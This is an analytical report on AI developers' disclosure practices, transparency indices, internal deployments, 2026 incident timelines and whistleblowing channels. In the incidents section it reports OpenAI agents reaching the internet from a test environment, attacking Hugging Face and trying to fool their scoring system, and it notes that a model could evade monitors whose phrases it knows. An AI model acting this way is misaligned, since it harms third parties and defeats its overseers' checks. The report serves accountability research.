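*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what a competitor might gain from a company's disclosures. If a company reveals how a model it uses internally relates to its public ones, others may learn of a new training run well before release. If it reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. That would speed up the race that worries many safety researchers, even though the disclosure was meant to make AI safer.

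Attackers could use a description of a company's defences. Someone who knows which phrases a monitor looks for can avoid them, and so could a model trying to escape oversight. Publishing how a company protects its weights also gives thieves some help. Charnock and colleagues think methods for shaping a model's behaviour are much safer to publish than the specific safeguards that catch violations.

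Facts about a dangerous capability can themselves be hazardous. To prove that a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, a researcher would need to show some of the guidance. Criminals can learn which model to try even from a bare statement that it can do this. Software researchers handle a similar problem by telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after it is fixed. But nobody can fix human vulnerability to a new pathogen in the 90 days often allowed for a software repair, so it may never be safe to publish the details.

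Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a frank internal assessment can become the main exhibit in a lawsuit. A company that looks hard for dangers will have more such documents than one that doesn't, so pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that confidential reviews could make companies more willing to be examined. If so, some secrecy would increase the total amount of safety information, although fewer people would see it.

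The history of tobacco shows why companies might expect to benefit from secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues recount that manufacturers funded public statements in 1954 that emphasised uncertainty about the harm from smoking, while their own research confirmed it. In 1998 the four largest American companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and estimates of the payments over the first 25 years run from $200 billion to $240 billion. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that openness could have spared the industry costly litigation, and that AI developers with good safety practices would reduce their exposure to lawsuits by publishing them. But the settlement came 44 years after the public statements, when most of the executives who chose secrecy had presumably retired, and it cost roughly $8 billion to $10 billion a year, shared among several companies. The prospect of a penalty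 that late gives today's managers little reason to publish.

These arguments are strongest for technical details and rarely justify hiding the fact that a company ran a test or that a model failed it. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts such as how models are related, and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders. They acknowledge that a company could still want secrecy because a regulator who reads the full account may find its practices inadequate, a motive that protects the company rather than the public.

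### What the main transparency index shows

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the broadest audit of what AI companies publish. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 questions, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. An October 2026 article in Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, still treats this edition as the current one.

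Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| What the questions cover | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 (27%) |
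| The model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 (46%) |
| Use after release, including monitoring and accountability | 36 | 17.8 (49%) |

The companies' average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind their models.

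In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. The 17-point drop is poor evidence of how much more secretive companies became. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several others stricter. In addition, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were among those that stopped. Some companies did withdraw information, though. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

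The total is also a fairly weak guide to safety. Only 25 of the questions concern risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability, including one on whether the company publishes a whistleblower policy. Naming its cloud provider can raise a company's total as much as publishing its risk tests.

The researchers found that companies often publish the results of risk tests but make them hard to check. Many give little detail about their methods, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

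Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one. This is far from unravelling, in which each company that publishes pushes the next to follow. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly sell to other businesses. Professional buyers may ask more questions and be less willing to accept missing answers, though these companies also have fewer cutting-edge technical secrets to protect.

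An index like this can measure whether a company has published something, though even that is hard to establish. For the six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for disclosures. Out of 100 questions per company, the agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13, and missed information that the team had found on an average of 8. The researchers combined the two searches but may still have missed some published facts. They also generally gave a point when a company clearly explained that a contract forbade it to disclose a fact, so a company could earn a point for a fact that remained secret.

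An audit of public documents cannot measure what companies leave unpublished. If one company runs 10 risk tests and publishes all the results, while another runs 40 and publishes the 12 most reassuring, an auditor who counts published results will rate the second company higher.

### Research papers that companies delay or block

The Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had stopped research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than competitors' models, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block papers about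 security vulnerabilities.

After a six-month embargo, a company may have replaced the model in question, so the finding comes too late to help the model's users, though other researchers can still learn from it. If managers instead ban worrying papers and approve reassuring ones, the published research will make the models look safer than they are. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many papers the managers banned.

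The best-known complaint about OpenAI's limits on publication comes from Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that some limits are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that "the constraints have become too much" for him. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

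Neither account includes a list of blocked papers. Brundage had several reasons for leaving, and the WIRED story is about jobs and growth rather than dangerous capabilities. The Google DeepMind report is more relevant to safety, but outsiders would need to read the blocked manuscripts to judge whether the managers were hiding a danger, protecting a method or rejecting weak research.

### Models that companies use before the public sees them

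A company normally publishes its main safety document, the system card, when it releases a model. By then its staff may have used the model for months. Charnock and colleagues argue that this internal use can be risky, especially if the model writes code, generates training data or tests other models. A faulty or stolen model could damage its successors before any outsider knew it existed.

Companies already disclose a little about how they use their own models internally. OpenAI has said that a research team used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development, and staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. The company allowed itself 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour before broad internal use began. Outsiders can tell from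 these statements that internal use matters, but not how often a person checks the model's work.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions that companies should answer. They don't count how many companies answer them now, so their paper is not an audit. They give priority to four facts which they think would be useful to outsiders and cost companies little:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for in its internal models, and how it plans to respond
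- how far those models' capabilities exceed those of its public models
- what safeguards the company has in place
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Under the proposal, companies would update their answers every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. California's SB 53 already requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these are confidential. Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which facts about internal models companies should make public.

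Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports to a regulator, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This seems too optimistic. The tobacco companies also left a written record, and it took decades to become public. Omitting a fact is also less risky than stating a falsehood, since an investigator must first discover that the fact existed.

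### When companies learned of incidents and when they told others

Incidents are a better test of openness than system cards because they can leave evidence outside the company. In 2026 several companies' models broke into real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases in the weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's cases involved three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

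| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models reach the open internet from a test environment | Late May | Late May | Unclear | August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
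| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta models break into real systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | In the weeks after the July attack | Meta |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

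OpenAI did not know either. It asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this message to 16 July and Forlini to 17 July. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, to ask for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that an internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day.

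Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the intrusion on 11 July. Most of that delay wasn't secrecy, because OpenAI hadn't yet discovered what its agents had done, and it told the public within about a day of finding out. Even a completely honest company can leave its victims uninformed if it monitors its models badly.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier warning is harder to excuse. An internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI staff described some of the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published its full report on 26 August. The public waited more than two months to hear about the May activity. OpenAI conceded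 that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have published the May events if Hugging Face had not announced the attack. Hugging Face had strong reasons to look for an intruder and warn its users, and it had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI discovered its own involvement. By the time OpenAI had to decide what to say, staying silent would have been dangerous. When a model misbehaves entirely inside a company, no outside victim is there to investigate and announce it. The incidents that become public may therefore make companies look more open than they are about the incidents that don't.

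An outsider also can't tell a slow investigation from a slow announcement without knowing when the company found out. The 30 July date for Anthropic is therefore little help in judging its candour, because it might have learned of the breaches in April or a few days before it published.

Companies also differ in how much they say. On 24 July, as other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Five days later, Hugging Face published a long technical account. OpenAI had by then offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's eventual 37-page report left out the instructions that researchers had given the agents and examples of the agents' messages. Security can't easily explain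 the second omission, since staff had already shown those examples at the conference.

Laws now set deadlines for reporting some incidents. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the European code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But these reports go to governments, and the public may never see them. The Next Web also notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI had not released.

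### What outside evaluators may publish

Companies increasingly let outside evaluators see what the public can't. Like employees, evaluators usually sign an NDA first because they may handle an unreleased model or read about its safeguards. The important question for the public is who decides what evaluators can say afterwards.

An evaluator can still publish an unwelcome conclusion if the company can only remove confidential details, but a company that has to approve the whole report can delay or block that conclusion. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a standard NDA, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR said that no other report on its website had needed such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI changed METR's findings, but readers could not have told if it had. Evaluators who publish their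 terms, as METR did, at least let readers decide how far to trust the result. Evaluators who work without a company's permission face legal risks.

Strict confidentiality can still make a company safer. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them non-public versions, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Publishing those weaknesses before they were fixed would have helped attackers. In such cases the public benefits from the fixes but learns little about how weak the safeguards had been.

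#### What redacted reports leave out

A company can also publish a risk report with parts removed. SB 53 allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Charnock and colleagues would withhold specific monitoring methods, detailed figures on computing power, and exactly where in the training process a company uses its models.

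Readers of a redacted report may learn that the company monitors its agents and has tried to fool its own monitors, but not how often it succeeded. That number is among the most useful for judging the risk, but it would also help an attacker decide whether to try. An evaluator who has read the full version can say whether the removed parts support the company's conclusion. But redactions mark only what the company wrote down, so if the report never included a failed test, readers would see no sign that anything was missing.

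#### Who sets the scope of an investigation

Even an evaluator with generous access usually answers the question the company asked. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' activity, including their raw reasoning, and the two groups published a 91-page analysis. METR thanked OpenAI and called this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. The analysis showed that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it, contrary to the common belief that they were looking for the answers to their test.

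But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. That week was enough to explain what the agents did, though it left out the late-May discovery, the June alert, and the days after the attack in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. The public has only OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew during those periods and why they didn't stop the tests.

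## Reporting channels inside AI companies and what employees say of them

An employee who learns that her company left a failed test out of a report will usually tell someone at the company before she considers going to a regulator or a newspaper. What happens next depends on who receives her complaint and what they must do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have partly described both in published policies. Other frontier developers have disclosed much less.

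### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the news about its exit papers. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), is dated 12 January. It lets anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", but the company handles the two kinds of report very differently.

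OpenAI defines misconduct as breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. Employees can report it to their manager, the human resources or legal department, the Compliance team, or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to update the employee within 30 days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns credible allegations to an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. If the case concerned retaliation, harassment or discrimination, the company may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing it.

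OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The employee doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking a rule, so the definition includes dangers that most American whistleblower law doesn't cover. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion, because evaluating them takes a lot of background knowledge. If that fails, an employee can go to Compliance, directly or through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

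OpenAI tells staff that this review is "not considered a formal investigation in nature". Reviewers ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, rather than whether they decided well. Compliance tells the employee when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing it.

Suppose the six engineers whose model can break into a well-defended network take their result to Compliance. If the executives who approved the launch hadn't seen the result, the review should inform them of it and could stop a dangerous release. If they had seen it, Compliance could close the matter because the right people had made an informed decision. The engineers would still object, but OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That rule is defensible for a company that makes many close decisions, but it makes the channel weakest when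 executives know about a danger and accept it.

OpenAI's distinction between misconduct and AI safety concerns is hard to apply. The company treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its public policy on severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern. An engineer who notices that a colleague skipped a required test seldom knows whether it was intentional. If she reasonably believes it may be misconduct, she would do well to report it as such, because OpenAI then commits to a deadline and, if the allegation is credible, an investigation.

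#### Authorities, journalists and outside researchers

OpenAI also tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company first. The authorities it names include the SEC, law enforcement agencies and Congress, and it suggests the California attorney general's hotline for "potentially catastrophic safety issues". This policy is clearly better than the agreements insiders complained about to the SEC in 2024.

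Journalists and private research groups are not authorities. OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, alongside theft and fraud, and asks staff to report misconduct they notice. The same hotline therefore takes reports about both dangerous models and colleagues who talk to the press. Using unapproved communication channels is also misconduct, and OpenAI cited the use of Signal as one reason for dismissing Balesni, Korbak and Wang. An employee who discusses a danger with an outside researcher could be formally investigated for how she disclosed it, although the danger itself gets only an informal review.

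Staff in the European Union have somewhat more protection. In an appendix for EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect a public disclosure if the company or an authority failed to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if the employee reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. OpenAI promises only in this appendix to get a person's explicit consent before revealing her identity beyond authorised staff, except where the law requires disclosure.

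### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a much narrower policy. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public commitments on catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by Karl Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Anthropic leaves other violations of law and other misconduct to unpublished policies. If an engineer reported that a colleague had obtained training data illegally, outsiders could not tell from the published policy who would investigate or how.

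At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. The officer oversees the scaling policy, so he should understand a report quickly, but it may well be about a decision he took part in. Reports about his own behaviour go to Anthropic's president, another co-founder. Employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider. Anthropic wrote the reporting policy for employees and board members, though outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel.

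Anthropic says the law protects employees from retaliation if they internally raise a concern about a breach of its scaling policy, and AIWI wanted to know which law it had in mind. The answer matters because a breach of the policy may not break any law.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index gave a later version of the policy, from March 2026, full marks for anonymous two-way communication and for covering failures to disclose risks. It gave no points for deadlines, an appeal process or a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee.

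The breaches an employee can report also change whenever Anthropic rewrites its commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Version 3.0, released earlier in the year, weakened the company's promise to pause development, a change the Future of Life Institute urged it to reverse. Conduct that an employee could once have reported as a breach may now comply with the policy. OpenAI's broader definition of a safety concern avoids this problem because it does not require a broken commitment.

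| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners |
| Who receives a safety report | Compliance, after ordinary discussion has failed | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
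| Reports about the people in charge | Conflict check for misconduct reports, but no separate route for senior leaders | The president, if the report concerns the officer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies through the Integrity Line | Yes, through NAVEX |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | None |
| Appeal | None | None |
| What other policies cover | Detailed rules of conduct, in staff handbooks | Other lawbreaking and misconduct |

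### What other developers disclose

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and it applies to contractors as well as employees. In a Future of Life Institute questionnaire in late 2025, Google said its internal policies also cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public. OpenAI answered the same questionnaire but did not tick the option for misleading statements.

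Meta lets its staff read its whistleblower policy but does not publish it. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will ultimately reach an internal governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer also leads the development of Meta's models, so he will receive complaints about his own projects.

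xAI has not published a policy either, although it has stated that staff can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. When it answered the 2025 questionnaire, violations of law were the only subject on the Future of Life Institute's list that it said its policy explicitly covered. Breaches of xAI's own safety framework and dangers that break no rule were both on that list. xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire.

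The French developer Mistral states that it has a whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for users to report problems. The code of ethics at Alibaba, a Chinese developer, directs employees to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing in the institute's questionnaire but answered other parts. These companies may have channels that they describe only to staff, but people choosing between employers can't compare them.

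### How outsiders rate the policies

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which rated the policies on 29 items in five categories: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Most items come from international standards and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Each item earns 0 to 10 points, with 0 if the Institute found no information, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores.

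| Company | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | Main evidence for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Answers to the questionnaire |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and answers to the questionnaire |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Answers to the 2025 questionnaire |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
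| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | Brief public statement |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | No policy found |

The Future of Life Institute scores Google DeepMind slightly higher than OpenAI, although outsiders can read OpenAI's policy and not Google's. The Institute assumes that companies answer its questionnaire truthfully and cannot check their answers. Meta's score more than doubled, but Meta had not answered the previous questionnaire, so part of the rise probably reflects what it told the Institute rather than better treatment of staff. The Institute also points out that Meta earned these points while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which Sarah Wynn-Williams has been fighting.

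The differences among the top three are too small to mean much. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that lets the company reply to anonymous reporters. Changing that score to 10 would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. The Institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, though such a channel is hard to find in the policy. Compliance may refer a concern to a board committee, but OpenAI gives employees no direct route to the committee.

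In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 earlier recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI still found no appeal process and no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal reporting channel and monthly updates on reports made through it, but OpenAI had not committed to the updates.

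The two raters are not independent. AIWI supported the Institute's research on whistleblowing policies, and the Institute signed AIWI's campaign for companies to publish those policies. AIWI says that Encode, an advocacy group whose founder sat on the Index's grading panel, also signed. When both raters call a company's policy weak, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, though anyone can check their reading of the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

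### The campaign to publish policies and results

AIWI began its publication campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, among them former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, it sorts companies by how much they disclose:

- Level 0: the company states that it has a policy and gives contact details.
- Level 1: outsiders can read the policy, including who can report, what they can report, how investigations work and what protection people get.
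- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and surveys of whether staff trust it.

These levels measure openness only. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show it treats whistleblowers badly.

Anthropic's place on the scale is unclear. AIWI counted it as the second company to publish a policy in December 2025, but in June 2026 only OpenAI had credit for Level 1 in the campaign's table. AIWI may not have updated the table, or it may have decided that a policy limited to one subject does not qualify.

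Some companies welcomed the campaign, but one sent AIWI the cease-and-desist letter that Koch has described without naming the sender. The Information, which also reported the letter, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument has some merit when an employee wants to hand over a test log, but very little when a company is asked to publish its policy, which explains whom to contact and how long an investigation takes. Neither the letter nor the sender's name is public, so outsiders can't tell what the company objected to, and one letter isn't much evidence about the rest of the industry.

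No company on AIWI's list had reached Level 2 by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, also scored all nine developers 0 on measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, it has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and has informally given METR some information about how staff used its channel.

Companies in other industries already publish such figures. The Future of Life Institute names Siemens, Volkswagen and Microsoft, which also develops AI. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54% published whistleblowing statistics. An AI company with four safety reports a year might reasonably worry that a detailed breakdown would identify the people who made them. It could still publish totals covering several years, including how many reports led it to change a decision and how many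 of the people who made reports have since left the company.

### What employees say

Most public information about employees' views of reporting channels comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One person said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

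A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took whistleblowing training. If so, employees at the insider's company could not find out how to report without drawing attention to themselves. A company could avoid this by training everyone or by publishing its policy so that employees can read it at home.

AIWI does not give the number of people it interviewed, how it chose them, or what it means by "a large share". People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may well distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders hold these views, and they describe the kinds of fear a policy would have to address, but they can't show how common those fears are or whether one company is better than another.

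#### The insider survey

AIWI developed a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff use. AIWI planned to publish a report but had released no results or sample size by June 2026.

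The survey is anonymous, so AIWI can't ask for proof of employment. Instead, it recruits through entry points that give some indication of who is responding, asks industry questions that outsiders would probably get wrong, and removes contradictory answers. These checks may also weaken the survey's promise of privacy. AIWI tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A frightened employee who notices the contradiction might decide not to take part.

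Even with perfect checks, the results will depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 60% of respondents say they don't trust their company's channel. The true share would be 33% if distrustful employees were three times as likely as others to answer, and 82% if fear made them a third as likely. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so the survey won't show which company's channel works best.

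Companies could get better answers by surveying all their staff through an independent firm. The Future of Life Institute suggests that, as good practice, at least 70% of staff should agree in an anonymised survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. But a company-wide average can hide a problem in the team that matters most. If 900 sales and product staff feel safe raising concerns and 100 safety researchers don't, the company passes with 90%.

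Leaks to journalists also give some indication of whether insiders trust internal channels. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. These insiders accepted the risks of leaking, but some may have tried an internal channel first, and the count excludes concerns that managers resolved.

### Can a company judge its own safety disputes?

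Colleagues are often the best people to settle a technical dispute. For example, whether a test shows that a model can break into real networks may depend on how closely the test network resembled a real one and how many attempts and how much help the model had. Someone on another team could rerun the test in an afternoon, while a state official would first have to find an expert and get access to the model. An internal review also keeps dangerous details and trade secrets inside the company.

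Informality has advantages too. Engineers might become reluctant to question one another's work if every disagreement about a test led to a formal investigation. Many safety concerns are differing judgements about an uncertain risk rather than reports of wrongdoing, and OpenAI's approach is reasonable for those.

The objection is that a company deciding whether to delay a launch has a large stake in the answer. The people who review the engineer's report work for the executives who want to launch, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets her appeal to anyone independent. OpenAI probably reduced the conflict of interest that Transformer criticised by giving the main role to Compliance instead of its legal team, but Compliance is still part of the company.

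Anonymity protects reporters less than it seems to, because the content of a report can reveal who could have made it. OpenAI says that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. But if only six engineers know a test result, their manager can narrow the source to those six. He can narrow it further if five of them have already told him they support the launch.

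A promise not to retaliate may also be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no legal rights unless the company clearly grants them, and that standard at-will contracts usually leave the company free to dismiss people. Federal law can also favour employees who report externally. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's reward programme, does not protect an employee from retaliation if she reports only within her company and not to the SEC.

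AIWI also cites figures on retaliation, but they don't establish that reporting internally first is more dangerous. According to AIWI, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as everyone else. But the 75% covers only people who won awards. If 95% of all whistleblowers report internally first, the retaliation figure is not evidence of extra risk. There is a simpler reason to think a confidential report to a regulator is safer: the employer may never learn who made it.

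AIWI suggests several questions for insiders to ask before reporting, including whether senior managers are likely to know about the problem already. The answer is probably the best guide to whether an internal channel will work. If a middle manager didn't pass on a test result, Compliance can get it to someone who will want to know, and faster than any regulator could. If the chief executive has read the result and approved the launch, a review that covers only whether the right person had enough information will change little, and the employee will have drawn attention to herself. AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, even at a company with a good policy.

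## What studies of other industries show about silence and whistleblowing

Nobody outside AI companies knows how many of their employees stay silent about a danger, or why. Researchers have better data on other industries. They have interviewed whistleblowers, recorded who exposes fraud, compared American states that restricted NDAs with states that didn't, and run laboratory games in which volunteers decide whether to report a dishonest boss. Most of these studies are about lawbreaking, so they apply less directly to an AI model that is dangerous but legal.

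### What happened to 30 well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, picked 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. One list came from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing. The researchers filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work. When the sources didn't settle a point, the researchers gave a range, so "57–67%" means 17 definite cases and 3 unclear ones.

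That range is their figure for retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, 20–30% of the whistleblowers unjustly lost their jobs, and 43–57% suffered career damage. As with the AI cases, press interest in dismissals probably makes these figures too high for whistleblowers in general. But a list of successes also leaves out people whose employers frightened them into giving up. The sample is also small, so even if the lists were perfectly representative, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

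At least 87% of the whistleblowers had some moral motive. Journalists and advocates probably favour people with admirable motives, which would push this figure up, although Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to correct for flattering ones. Conscience may not have been enough on its own, since at least a third of the whistleblowers held a grudge and 27% had a financial motive, although only four used a legal procedure that could have paid them a reward.

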